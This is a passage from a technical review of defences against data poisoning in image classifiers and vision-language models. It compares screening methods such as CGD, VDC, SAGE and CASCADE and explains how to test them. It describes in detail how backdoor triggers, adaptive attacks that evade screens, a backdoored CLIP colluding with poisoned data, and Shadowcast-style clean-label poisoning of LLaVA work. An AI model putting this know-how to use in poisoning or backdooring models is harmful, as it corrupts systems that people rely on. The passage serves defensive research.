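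With little compute, the defender can check for router failures by running VDC on a random sample of the images that the router passed. In the WaNet test on ImageNet-100, about 10% of the images were poisoned, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 poisoned ones. VDC would flag around 11% of the sample, far above its normal 1.55%, and the defender would know that the router had failed. This won't work for rare poison, because the sample would usually contain none.

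### CGD: flag when either signal is extreme

Researchers have started to build hybrid systems. Perry, Perry and colleagues presented one at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences in January 2026, in *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Image Datasets Using a Vision-Language Hybrid Pipeline*.

An earlier system, CGD, uses a version of the either rule. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), Xu, Yang and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data. They then give each image two scores, one from CLIP and one from the classifier as it was after five rounds of training. Both scores are the cross-entropy loss for the image's given label *y*:

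*S* = −ln *p*(*y* | image)

Suppose CLIP gives "airplane" a probability of 0.02 for the patched frog. CLIP's loss is then 3.9, which is high enough to suggest that the label is wrong. If the classifier has already learned the white square and gives "airplane" a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.01. A loss that low so early in training suggests that the classifier has learned a shortcut. An airplane with faint stripes and the correct label would have a low CLIP loss, but the classifier's loss might still reveal that the image is poisoned.

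CGD ranks the images by each score. It flags an image if its CLIP loss is in the highest 10% or its classifier loss is in the lowest 10%. It treats an image as clean if its CLIP loss is outside the highest 20% and its classifier loss is outside the lowest 20%, and sets the rest aside. (The paper gives these two thresholds in both orders, but the groups would overlap if they were the other way round.)

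CGD flags images by rank, so it always flags between 10% and 20% of the dataset, even if there is no poison. At a poisoning rate of 5%, at least half of the flagged images must be clean. The two signals also tend to flag different clean images, because CLIP has a high loss on unclear images and the classifier has a low loss on the easiest ones. Deleting every flagged image would therefore waste many clean ones.

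Xu and colleagues use the flagged images to repair the classifier instead. They continue training it with a loss made up of three terms:

*L* = *L*(relearn) + 0.025 *L*(unlearn) + 0.0005 *L*(distil)

The relearning term rewards the classifier for predicting correct labels on the clean group. The unlearning term penalises it for predicting the given labels of the flagged images, and the distillation term pulls its predictions for those images towards CLIP's.

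CGD was tested on CIFAR-10 against eleven attacks, including three clean-label attacks and two that leave the pictures untouched. It reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The best of the eight competing defences left the attack success rate at 20.3%. Splitting the data took 60 seconds and the repair took 98 seconds, on top of 997 seconds to train the original classifier.

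One of the experiments removed parts of the loss to see what each contributes:

| Loss terms | Average accuracy | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Relearn | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Relearn and unlearn | 93.0% | 53.5% |
| Relearn and distil | 92.9% | 13.5% |
| All three | 93.1% | 0.1% |

CLIP's guidance clearly matters for the repair, since clean-label attacks still succeeded 93.8% of the time without it. But this experiment doesn't measure how much CLIP helps find the poison, because it changes how CGD treats the flagged images, not how it selects them.

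On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, CLIP classified only 13.4% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so it contributed almost no semantic information. CGD still reduced the success rate of two attacks to 0.1% and 8.6%, but a third, BPP, succeeded every time. This gives some indirect evidence that the classifier's loss is enough to defend against the first two attacks, while defending against BPP requires a working semantic check.

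CLIP doesn't have to be very accurate, however. When Xu and colleagues added noise to its outputs until it was right only 7.5% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, no attack they tested succeeded more than 5% of the time. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so 7.5% is 15 times better than guessing. A defender deciding whether CLIP suits a dataset should compare CLIP's accuracy on it with chance.

They also tried two adaptive attacks. One hid random parts of a stripe trigger or varied its strength, to avoid an unusually low loss in the classifier. The split missed some of these images, but they carried little of the trigger, and the attack succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. The other mixed features of two classes in one picture and labelled it as a third. CLIP confused the first two classes but still gave the false label a high loss, so this attack succeeded at most 1.2% of the time.

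### A backdoor in CLIP itself

CLIP can itself have a backdoor, so Xu and colleagues also ran CGD with three compromised versions of CLIP. "Dataset's trigger" means the attack planted in the suspect data, and "CLIP's trigger" means the one planted in CLIP.

| Backdoor in CLIP | Accuracy | Success of dataset's trigger | Success of CLIP's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different trigger | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
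| Same trigger, different target | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Same trigger, same target | 92.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the last row, the compromised CLIP would also classify the patched frog as an airplane, so the semantic check would pass it. CGD still flags the frog because the classifier's loss is unusually low. This is good evidence for the either rule, since the compromised CLIP could have cleared the frog under agreement or routing. But Xu and colleagues used only the simple BadNets patch, which the classifier learns quickly. A trigger that it learns more slowly might pass both checks.

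PRISM, a later system from the same group, was tested against the same collusion without a statistical check on the training data. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues use a vision-language model to audit a deployed classifier's predictions, not to screen its training data. If the vision-language model gives a prediction too little support, PRISM substitutes that model's own answer. It also keeps running averages of accepted images and adjusts its thresholds to them. On CIFAR-10, the vision-language model alone cut average attack success to 0.4% but was only 86.7% accurate. Averaging its scores with the classifier's raised accuracy to 94.7% but left attack success at 75.7%, presumably because a backdoored classifier is very confident when the trigger is present. PRISM reached 93.2% accuracy with 0.8% attack success. These comparisons isolate the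 effect of the semantic check fairly well, since the vision-language model stops the attacks by itself and the statistical monitoring recovers most of the lost accuracy. When the two models colluded by sharing a trigger and target, the attack on PRISM succeeded 100% of the time.

### Using a semantic check to supply clean images

A semantic check can also supply the clean subset that some statistical checks need. Xu and colleagues tested four defences that normally use a clean subset of about 5% of the training data, replacing that subset with the images that CGD had classed as clean. Average attack success fell for three of them, including Mode Connectivity Repair, where it dropped from 55.0% to 8.1%. It rose for the fourth, I-BAU, from 17.3% to 23.3%. The CGD subset was much larger, at around 70% of the data, which may account for much of the improvement.

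VDC could supply the 2,000 images that confusion training needs in the same way. After VDC screens the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, about four poisoned images remain among 44,000. A random 2,000 of these would contain 0.2 poisoned images on average, so the subset would usually be clean. Clean-label poison would pass VDC, though, and could end up in the subset. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested five defences that rely on a clean subset and found that all five failed once just under 1% of the subset was poisoned.

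### MISF: iteration from generated images

In *MISF* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues use multimodal models to give a classifier a good start, then let it choose its own training data:

1. ChatGPT writes ten descriptions of each class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes 50 pictures from each description.
2. A ResNet-50 classifier trains on these 500 pictures per class and a small set of verified clean images.
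3. The classifier examines the suspect data and selects the images whose labels match its predictions, provided that it is confident enough.
4. The classifier trains on the newly selected images and examines the data again.
5. The process stops when the classifier has become less certain about more than half of the images it selected earlier. It flags everything it never selected.

The method measures uncertainty by Gini impurity, 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the probability of class *k*. The classifier selects an image only if its prediction matches the label and the impurity is below 0.5. Suppose it gives a blurred airplane probabilities of 0.5 for "airplane", 0.3 for "bird" and 0.2 for "ship". The impurity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, so the classifier doesn't select the image yet, although the label matches. It may select it in a later round, after training on more real airplanes.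 For the patched frog, the classifier should predict "frog", which doesn't match the label "airplane".

The multimodal models never process the suspect images and contribute only through the generated pictures. This limits the computation they need, because the defender generates a fixed number of pictures per class regardless of dataset size. But no vision-language model corrects the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier selects a few poisoned images, it trains on them, starts to learn the trigger and may select more in the next round. A pipeline could reduce this risk by using a vision-language model to check a sample of the images selected in each round.

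Chen and colleagues tested MISF with four attacks on aerial photographs from RESISC45 and on pictures of cats and dogs from Oxford-IIIT Pets:

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | 10% | 99.7% | 3.6% |
| RESISC45 | 1% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 10% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 1% | 99.9% | 4.5% |

The comparison method used the vision-language model BLIP to classify each image and flagged those where BLIP's answer disagreed with the label. It found 97% to 100% of the poisoned images but also flagged half of the clean ones. The false positive rate was within 0.2 percentage points of 50% for every attack on both datasets, which is odd because a model's accuracy would normally differ between aerial photographs and pets. CLIP classified 87.3% of the pet images correctly in the CGD experiments, so a similar comparison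 using CLIP might have flagged about 13% of the clean pet images. MISF would still do better, but by a much smaller margin.

An ablation on accidental labelling errors measures what the generated pictures add, with results averaged over both datasets and both ways of assigning wrong labels.

| Starting data | 20% wrong labels: true / false positive rate | 40% wrong labels: true / false positive rate |
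|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures only | 97.5% / 8.3% | 97.3% / 12.1% |
| Verified images only | 98.8% / 7.7% | 98.8% / 5.4% |
| Both | 98.9% / 6.7% | 99.0% / 4.5% |

If a defender already has verified images, adding generated images lowers the false positive rate by about one percentage point and barely affects detection. Generated images matter more when there are no verified ones, since the method still works reasonably well with generated images alone. However, the ablation included no poisoned images, and a trigger could affect the classifier's selections differently from scattered errors. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that MISF is meant only for altered labels.

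### What to do with flagged images

Removing flagged images is the simplest option, and it is fairly harmless when the false positive rate is low. When Zhu and colleagues removed the images that VDC had flagged, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 93%, but it dropped to 87.8% with SPECTRE, which flagged 22% of the clean images. Average accuracy can stay high even if the model gets worse on some kinds of images. If most false flags are blurred airplanes, for example, the model may get worse at recognizing blurred airplanes. Counting the flagged images in each class before deleting any would help catch uneven removals.

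Removing poisoned samples works best before training. In the CGD experiment, further training on the clean group alone left the backdoor working 86.3% of the time. A developer who has already trained on poisoned samples should therefore retrain from scratch or actively remove the backdoor.

**Relabelling** keeps the image and replaces its label, much as *BYORn* replaces implausible responses. CGD's distillation is a soft form of relabelling that trains the classifier to match CLIP's probabilities for all the classes. Together with relearning, it reduced attack success to 13.5%. CLIP is right about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, so relabelling 4,500 poisoned images would leave roughly 450 with wrong labels, though not all of these would still have the attacker's target label. Relabelling clean images that were flagged by mistake is riskier, because they tend to be harder for models to classify.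 A sensible compromise is to relabel flagged images only when the model is confident and delete the rest.

**Unlearning** repairs a model that has already learned the backdoor, so it isn't part of screening before training. In CGD, it took about a tenth of the time it took to train the classifier. Mistakenly flagging clean samples does more harm in unlearning than in removal, because the unlearning term pushes the model away from the flagged samples' labels, which may be correct. This may be why CGD gives that term so little weight and adds guidance from CLIP.

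Human review suits dirty-label poison because a reviewer can easily spot, for example, a frog labeled as an airplane. VDC flagged about 5,750 images in CIFAR-10. If each took five seconds to check, a reviewer would need about eight hours.

The defender can shorten the review queue by deleting the images that both checks flag and sending a reviewer those that only one flags. With VDC and confusion training, and again assuming independence, about 4,400 images are deleted without review, six of them clean. The reviewer gets around 1,550 images, of which 97 are poisoned, and needs a little over two hours. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the pipeline catches as many poisoned images as deleting everything that either check flags, but it deletes only six clean ones. This seems the best use of two checks when a person is available, although the defender still has to query the vision-language model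 about nearly every image.

People are far less reliable at spotting clean-label poison, in which the image is altered but the label is unchanged. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label samples. Finding these samples takes slow forensic work, so a defender can verify only a few.

### Starting from a few verified examples

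SAGE, a system built by Han and colleagues, by default needs 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. It compares every other image with these 22 and removes those that look more like the poisoned images than the clean ones.

The comparison uses embeddings from a small model that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to place pictures from the same class close together. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between suspect image *i* and verified image *j*, and let *g*ⱼ be 1 if image *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that image *i* is poisoned is:

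*ĝ*ᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ) *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ*s*ᵢⱼ)

SAGE removes the image if this estimate is at least 0.5. The scale τ, which the small model learns during training, determines how much the closest examples count. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all twenty clean ones. With τ = 10, the estimate is 0.67 and SAGE removes the image. With τ = 5, it is 0.31 and the image stays, because the twenty clean examples outweigh the two poisoned ones.

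SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 in tests with three clean-label attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the victim model misclassify one chosen image. It removed between 769 and 995 images, at most 2% of the dataset, and 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded in no more than 5% of trials. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but this still reduced attack success from 30% to 10%.

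The results were weaker for clean-label backdoors:

| Attack | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities, BadNets trigger | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked Oddities, SIG trigger | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended trigger | 93.8% | 46.2% |

A backdoor that works 46% of the time is still a serious problem. Among the other defences, only FLARE did better on all three Wicked Oddities variants, and it removed so much data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

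In one test, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when its clean examples covered every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random. If the verified set contains a poisoned airplane but no clean one, an ordinary airplane may resemble the poisoned example more than anything else in the set.

SAGE compares images with each other without checking whether their labels are true, so it is not a semantic check, but it could follow one in a pipeline. The other checks would flag images, an investigator would confirm that at least two of them are poisoned, and SAGE would then search the rest of the dataset for similar images, taking about four minutes per 50,000 images. If all the earlier checks miss the attack, the investigator has to find the first examples some other way, perhaps by working back from a wrong prediction.

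## Testing a pipeline on clean and poisoned datasets

When other researchers tested VDC on CIFAR-10, they measured a false positive rate about nine times as high as the one its developers had measured. Defenders therefore need to test a screen themselves, on data like their own and with the models, questions and thresholds they intend to use.

### The procedure

1. Take a clean dataset that resembles the data to be screened, including the sizes of its classes.
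2. Make poisoned copies that differ only in the attack and the poisoning rate. The images poisoned at the lowest rate should also be poisoned at the higher ones, so that a change in the results comes from the rate and not from the choice of images.
3. Run the statistical check, the semantic check and the combined pipeline on every copy, including the clean one.
4. Delete what each screen flags and train the victim model from scratch on the rest. Train it on the unscreened copies too.
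5. Measure each trained model's accuracy on clean pictures and the attack success rate.

The unscreened copies are necessary because some attacks barely work at low poisoning rates, so a low success rate after screening doesn't by itself show that the screen worked. Zhu and colleagues found that without screening, the warping attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 95% of the time with 4,500 poisoned images but only 13% with 450. After SCAn removed about a third of the 450, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Removing poison is unlikely to have strengthened the attack, so the increase is probably variation between training runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how large that variation is.

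At least one of the poisoning rates tested should be high enough for the attack to work reliably. Success can rise abruptly with the rate. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, trained models on traffic signs with a small patch as the trigger. The attack succeeded 1.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.002% and 88% of the time at 0.01%. But they chose new images to poison in every pass through the data, so the models were trained on many more poisoned images than these rates indicate. A test should poison a fixed set of images, as a real attacker would.

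Retraining takes most of the time. Six attacks at three poisoning rates, plus the clean dataset, make 19 copies of the dataset. Each copy is used to train seven models, one for each of the three screens, one for each screen's random-deletion control, and one without screening. With three seeds, that makes 399 training runs. CGD's developers needed 997 seconds to train a CIFAR-10 classifier, and at that speed the runs would take about 110 hours one after another.

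### Controls

Deleting data changes the trained model even if the screen flags the wrong images, so the basic control is to delete the same number of images at random. In Zhu and colleagues' test at the higher poisoning rate, SPECTRE deleted about 13,600 images, which lowered accuracy by about five points. Deleting that many images at random would show how much of the loss came from having less data and how much from losing those particular images.

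A stricter control deletes as many random images from each class as VDC flagged in that class. In the same test, 9,500 images had the label "airplane", and 4,500 of them were poisoned. VDC flagged about 49% of that class, so the matching control would delete nearly half of the poisoned images without examining any images. If attack success fell in the control too, part of VDC's benefit would come from shrinking the target class.

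Researchers have to report accuracy and attack success together. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCADE, a two-stage screen for image-caption pairs. With the first stage alone, seven of nine attacks never succeeded after retraining, but average ImageNet accuracy was only 30.2%, compared with 58.9% without a defence. The full method kept accuracy at 58.2% and cut average attack success to 0.1%.

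Testers should fix thresholds before looking at the poisoned copies. Zhu and colleagues kept VDC's threshold at 0.5 throughout but gave D-BR the true poisoning rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. Chen and colleagues report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches every poisoned pair. Finding that threshold requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, so the figure is useful for comparing scores but doesn't predict how a screen with a preset threshold will perform.

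Chen and colleagues' results for DAO, the local-density method, also contain a contradiction. For the patch attack, they report that DAO catches all the poison at a false positive rate of 2.06% and has an AUC of 95.27%. But a score that catches all the poison at that rate must have an AUC of at least 97.94%, so the two numbers can't come from the same ranking. Their results for the blended trigger have the same problem. The comparison with DAO is therefore less reliable than it looks in the table of results.

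If the defender tunes anything on poisoned data, the final test should use a different type of attack. Two patches of different colours are too similar. The target class should vary as well. Chen and colleagues replaced their usual target, "banana", with "volcano" and obtained AUCs of 99.3% to 99.9% on six attacks. With three targets at once, the AUC was at least 98.2%.

**Ordinary label noise** belongs in some of the copies because it can change which attacks a screen stops. On clean-labelled CIFAR-10 with 9% poison, the TrojanNN attack succeeded 2.3% of the time after confusion training had screened the data. When Zhu and colleagues also gave 10% of the images accidental wrong labels, it succeeded 56% of the time. With STRIP, the same attack's success rate instead fell from 81% to 2%, so some of this may again be variation between runs. The test should count detected poison and detected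 labelling errors separately, because a combined rate doesn't show which of the two the screen missed.

**Results by class** matter most when some classes are rare. Suppose a clean dataset has one class of 5,000 images and nine classes of 50. If a screen flags 2% of the large class and 30% of each small one, the overall false positive rate is only 4.3%, even though the rare classes have lost nearly a third of their images.

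Rare classes also make statistical checks less effective. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made CIFAR-10 unbalanced by shrinking nine of its ten classes, then added triggers to images from the small classes and gave them the large class's label. The table shows the average true positive rate over ten attacks for each ratio of the large class's size to that of a small class.

| Check | 2 times larger | 100 times larger |
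|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 74.8% | 3.7% |
| STRIP | 51.2% | 24.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 42.6% | 24.0% |
| Activation clustering | 37.0% | 14.8% |
| RPP | 91.2% | 71.3% |

RPP is Lin and colleagues' own method, and they didn't tune the others for unbalanced data. Still, confusion training did very well on balanced CIFAR-10 in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but in these tests on unbalanced data it found none of the poison from seven of the ten attacks. Attacks on handwritten digits also succeeded more often as the imbalance grew, even though the number of poisoned images stayed the same. If a defender's real data has rare classes, a balanced benchmark would make a screening method look far better than it is on that data. A semantic check that judges each image alone should be less sensitive to class sizes, but Lin and colleagues didn't test one.

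### What a flag means when poison is rare

If π is the poisoning rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the precision is:

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table applies VDC's average rates on CIFAR-10, 99.91% and 2.75%, to 50,000 images.

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
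| 4,500 | 9% | 4,496 | 1,251 | 5,747 | 78% |
| 450 | 0.9% | 450 | 1,363 | 1,813 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 50 | 1,374 | 1,424 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 5 | 1,375 | 1,380 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1,375 | 1,375 | – |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would look at about 28 clean images for every poisoned one among those flagged. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, or 27 times lower than VDC's.

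It is hard to tell from the number of flags whether a dataset has been poisoned. A clean dataset produces about 1,375 flags and one with 50 poisoned images about 1,424. Even if false flags were independent, their number would typically vary by about 37 from one dataset to another, so an extra 49 wouldn't be unusual. Not knowing the exact false positive rate is a bigger problem, because a rate of 2.85% instead of 2.75% would produce 50 more flags.

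Counting flags by class helps if the attacker targets a single class. A class of 5,000 clean images produces about 138 false flags, give or take 12, so 50 more would stand out. The defender has to know the normal false-flag rate for each class, since some classes are harder to recognise than others, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate now changes the count by only five. An attacker could respond by spreading the poison over several target classes.

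### Thresholds with a stated false-alarm rate

A defender can derive the threshold from clean data with conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into error rates without assuming the scores follow any particular distribution.

Suppose a defender has CLIP similarity scores for 999 trusted image-caption pairs, sorted from lowest to highest. A new clean pair from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps before, between and after these scores. Ten of the gaps lie below the tenth-lowest score, so a screen that flags every pair below that score will flag a new clean pair 1% of the time.

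The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of 999 pairs. For any one set, the true rate will typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%. The smallest nonzero rate that *n* trusted samples can support is 1/(*n* + 1). The method suits VDC's score less well because six questions allow only seven scores and many images tie, so a threshold can produce only a few false-alarm rates.

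The result depends on exchangeability, meaning that the trusted samples and the clean samples under test could swap places without changing the distribution of their scores. Three recent conformal methods show how easily this condition can fail, and not all of them limit false alarms.

**RPP** screens training images. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then adds random noise to each image several times and measures how much the model's predictions change:

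ΔP(*x*) = (1/*J*) Σⱼ maxᵧ |*p*ᵧ(*x*) − *p*ᵧ(*x* + εⱼ)|

Here *p*ᵧ is the probability of class *y*, εⱼ is the noise, and *J* is the number of noisy copies, which was three in the main tests. The white square should keep the prediction for the patched frog at "airplane" despite the noise, so its score should be lower than an ordinary frog's. The threshold comes from clean calibration images.

Lin and colleagues used 100 calibration images and aimed for a false positive rate of 5%. Rounding puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest score, so the expected rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. The rates they measured ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.0% to 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet, depending on how unbalanced the classes were.

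The highest rates are larger than a calibration set of only 100 images can explain. If the images were exchangeable, about 95% of calibration sets would give a true rate between 2% and 11%. The cause may be that the preliminary model trained on the suspect images but presumably not on the calibration images. Models tend to give steadier predictions for images they have trained on, which would lower the scores of clean suspect images and push more of them below the threshold. A defender could test this by splitting the suspect data in two, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half.

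RPP is also guaranteed to detect triggers above a certain size, which depends on the noise and the model's predictions. When the researchers used weaker triggers and raised the poisoning rate to 10% so that the attack still worked, RPP found 99.7% of the poisoned images in balanced data but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

**CASCADE** screens training pairs and limits a different error. Its first stage uses a captioning model to predict the text embedding that would suit each image, then measures how much worse the actual caption fits. It accepts the pairs that fit well and treats the 100 worst as a sample of the poison. The second stage compares the remaining captions with those 100. Let *a* be one minus a caption's average cosine similarity to the sample, and *a*ᵢ the same measure for each sample caption compared with the other 99. The conformal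 p-value is:

*p* = (1 + number of *a*ᵢ ≥ *a*) / 101

If three of the 100 sample captions are at least as far from the others as the new caption is, then *p* = 4/101, or about 0.04. With a limit of 0.05, CASCADE accepts the pair as clean because its caption is too unlike the suspected poison.

The second stage is guaranteed to accept at most 5% of the poisoned pairs that reach it. The guarantee doesn't limit how many clean pairs the screen rejects, and it doesn't cover poison that the first stage has already accepted. It assumes that the 100 worst-fitting pairs are a fair sample of the poison. In tests on eight attacks, 92% to 98% of these pairs were poisoned, but the worst-fitting poison isn't necessarily typical. In a dataset with no poison, the method would still pick 100 pairs and reject captions that resemble them, so testing it on clean data is especially important.

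With the threshold set to catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE had an average false positive rate of 5.8%. The poisoning rate in those tests was 0.5%, so only about 8% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

**The Conformal Separability Test**, from Esfandiari and colleagues, compares a model trained on a clean dataset with one trained on a possibly poisoned version. For each input, the defender finds each model's set of plausible labels at a chosen threshold ε and flags the input if the two sets share no label. For the patched frog, the clean model's set might contain only "frog" and the poisoned model's set only "airplane".

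For each of the two lists, the probability that a clean input's true label is missing should be at most ε. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)² if the lists are independent, and at most 2ε if they aren't. For ε = 0.05, these limits are 9.75% and 10%. The false alarm rates measured on CIFAR-10 were much lower, between 0% and 1.6%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the test missed 1.4% of the triggered images with ε = 0.05.

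The paper's claim that effective poisoning is always detectable follows largely from its definition of an effective attack. The definition requires the poisoned model to accept only the target label and the clean model to reject it, so the two models' lists of accepted labels can't overlap.

The method is meant to protect training data, but the researchers measured these error rates on 500 clean and 500 triggered images that neither model had trained on, which is closer to checking live inputs than to screening a training set. In another experiment, on a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew, the test had to recognise the unaltered picture that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify, rather than the poisoned training images. The method also needs a clean version of the dataset. If the dataset is fixed, anyone who has the clean version can train on that instead, so the test makes more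 sense for a source that was once clean and has since grown or changed.

### Benchmarks that the screening model may have seen

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have been online for years, so a vision-language model may have been trained on their images, perhaps with the correct labels. Such a model might recognise a blurred picture of an airplane from memory when it couldn't recognise an equally blurry new one. The test would then understate the false positive rate and perhaps overstate the true positive rate.

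In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi‑Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated open vision-language models by training them on popular benchmarks. Existing detection methods either failed to identify the contaminated models or gave inconsistent results. Their method changes the meaning of the test items in controlled ways, because a model that has memorised the originals does badly on the changed versions. This can show that a model is contaminated, but it doesn't measure how much a screen's error rates improve as a result.

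CASCADE's results give a rough idea of how much a model's familiarity with a dataset affects screening. The captioning model in its first stage had trained on COCO, and Chen and colleagues tested the screen on poisoned versions of COCO and two other datasets. Over eight attacks, the average AUC was 98.3% on COCO, 98.4% on Visual Genome and 97.0% on Flickr-PASCAL. Visual Genome shares many pictures with COCO, so the comparison with Flickr-PASCAL is more informative. If familiarity explained that whole difference, it would raise AUC by about 1.3 points. But Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Flickr-PASCAL's small size and looser captions. CASCADE compares embeddings, and the effect could be larger for a model that answers questions.

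The most direct check is to photograph new objects from the same classes, or collect pictures published after the model's training data ends, and shrink them to the benchmark's resolution. With 2,000 new pictures, the sampling error on a false positive rate of 2.75% is about 0.4 percentage points, so a rate of 5% would be a clear warning, although the new pictures might be harder for other reasons. Private data that was never online is even better, especially if it resembles what the defender will screen.

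### Label errors in the reference data

The "clean" dataset in step 1 contains some accidental labelling errors. When a semantic check correctly flags one, the test counts it as a false positive. Zhu and colleagues treated every original label as correct, so some of VDC's 1,251 false positives on CIFAR-10 may be images that were already mislabelled.

Label errors in the original datasets can have raised VDC's measured false positive rate only slightly. VDC flagged 1.55% of the unaltered images in ImageNet-100, so even if every flag was right, correcting the labels would lower the rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. For CIFAR-10, the limit is 2.75 points. The datasets may contain many more label errors that VDC missed. It found over 92% of the artificial errors in ImageNet-100, but human annotators confuse things that look alike, and a vision-language model may confuse them too.

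At five seconds per picture, a person could check all 1,251 flagged pictures in under two hours and count how many flags were right. The reviewer should also see a random sample of unflagged pictures, mixed in with the others so that the flags don't influence the decisions. Reviewing only the flagged pictures would correct cases where a right flag was counted as an error, but it wouldn't find pictures that the screen should have flagged and didn't.

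Label errors do more damage in a conformal calibration set. In the example with 999 trusted pairs, the threshold was the tenth-lowest score. Suppose ten of the captions, about 1%, belong to other pictures. Those pairs will probably have the ten lowest scores, about as low as dirty-label poison. The threshold then falls among scores typical of poison, and much of the poison passes. The false-alarm rate is still 1%, but most of those alarms are now for mislabelled pairs. A defender who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% therefore needs calibration data in which far fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, which usually means checking the lowest-scoring pairs by hand before setting the threshold.

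## Poison whose images and text agree

Clean-label poison matches its text about as well as clean data does, so a mismatch check flags both at roughly the same rate. At VDC's false positive rate of 2.75% on CIFAR-10, a defender could expect it to flag about 14 of 500 clean-label poisoned images. Making the threshold strict enough to catch 90% of the poison would also delete about 90% of the clean images. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and better models won't remove it, since even a perfect model would find the labels correct.

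### The frog example with true labels

The patched frog had a false label. An attacker who wants the victim model to classify frogs as airplanes can also use correctly labelled photographs of airplanes. The attacker alters them too faintly for a person to notice, but enough that the victim's image encoder gives them embeddings much like a frog's. During training, the model learns to label such embeddings "airplane". An unaltered photograph of a frog later produces a similar embedding, so the model classifies it as an airplane.

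This attack needs neither a trigger nor a mislabelled image. The poisoned picture looks to a person, and probably to the screening model, like the sharp airplane image in the earlier example, which scored 5/6 on VDC's questions and stayed in the dataset.

A possible exception is a screening model that uses the same image encoder as the victim. It may also mistake the altered airplane for a frog, and its answers would then contradict the label. Li and colleagues tested something close to this by measuring CLIP similarity on Shadowcast, an attack of this type. The poisoned pairs typically scored slightly lower than clean ones, but a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean pairs caught only 2% of the poisoned ones.

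### How few samples are enough

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. They fine-tuned it on 3,500 clean image-description pairs plus the poison. In two tasks, the poison was meant to make the model give a wrong name, calling Donald Trump "Joe Biden" or an engine warning light a low-fuel light. In the other two, it was meant to make the model describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for physical health.

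With 30 poisoned samples, less than 1% of the data, both naming attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, the rate passed 95% for the politicians and 80% for the warning lights. Accuracy on GQA, a standard set of questions about pictures, was 59.7% for the clean model and between 59.2% and 60.1% for the poisoned ones. The video-game results are harder to interpret because the clean model already gave the false answer for about half of the test images.

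Xu and colleagues varied the amount of poison but always used the same clean data, so their results don't show whether 50 samples would still be enough in a much larger dataset. The attack was less effective but generally still worked when they prepared the images with a different model from the one they attacked.

The researchers tested no filters and left defences to future work. The attack remained effective on all four tasks with random cropping and resizing during training, and on three with JPEG compression. Human evaluators rated the poisoned model's answers, not the poisoned samples, so the main evidence that people can't spot the poison is how small the changes are.

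Li and colleagues later tested filters on Shadowcast and MP-Nav, a 2025 attack that chooses concepts and images more carefully than Shadowcast does. MP-Nav succeeded 94% of the time without a defence, and the reported detection rates imply that it used only about 20 poisoned samples. CLIP similarity found none of the poison from either attack. Local-density detection found half of the Shadowcast samples and a tenth of the MP-Nav ones. On CBV, a clean-label backdoor from 2026, CLIP similarity, local-density detection and VDC each found between 8% and 13% of the poisoned samples, although CBV succeeded only 4.4% of the time in this test.

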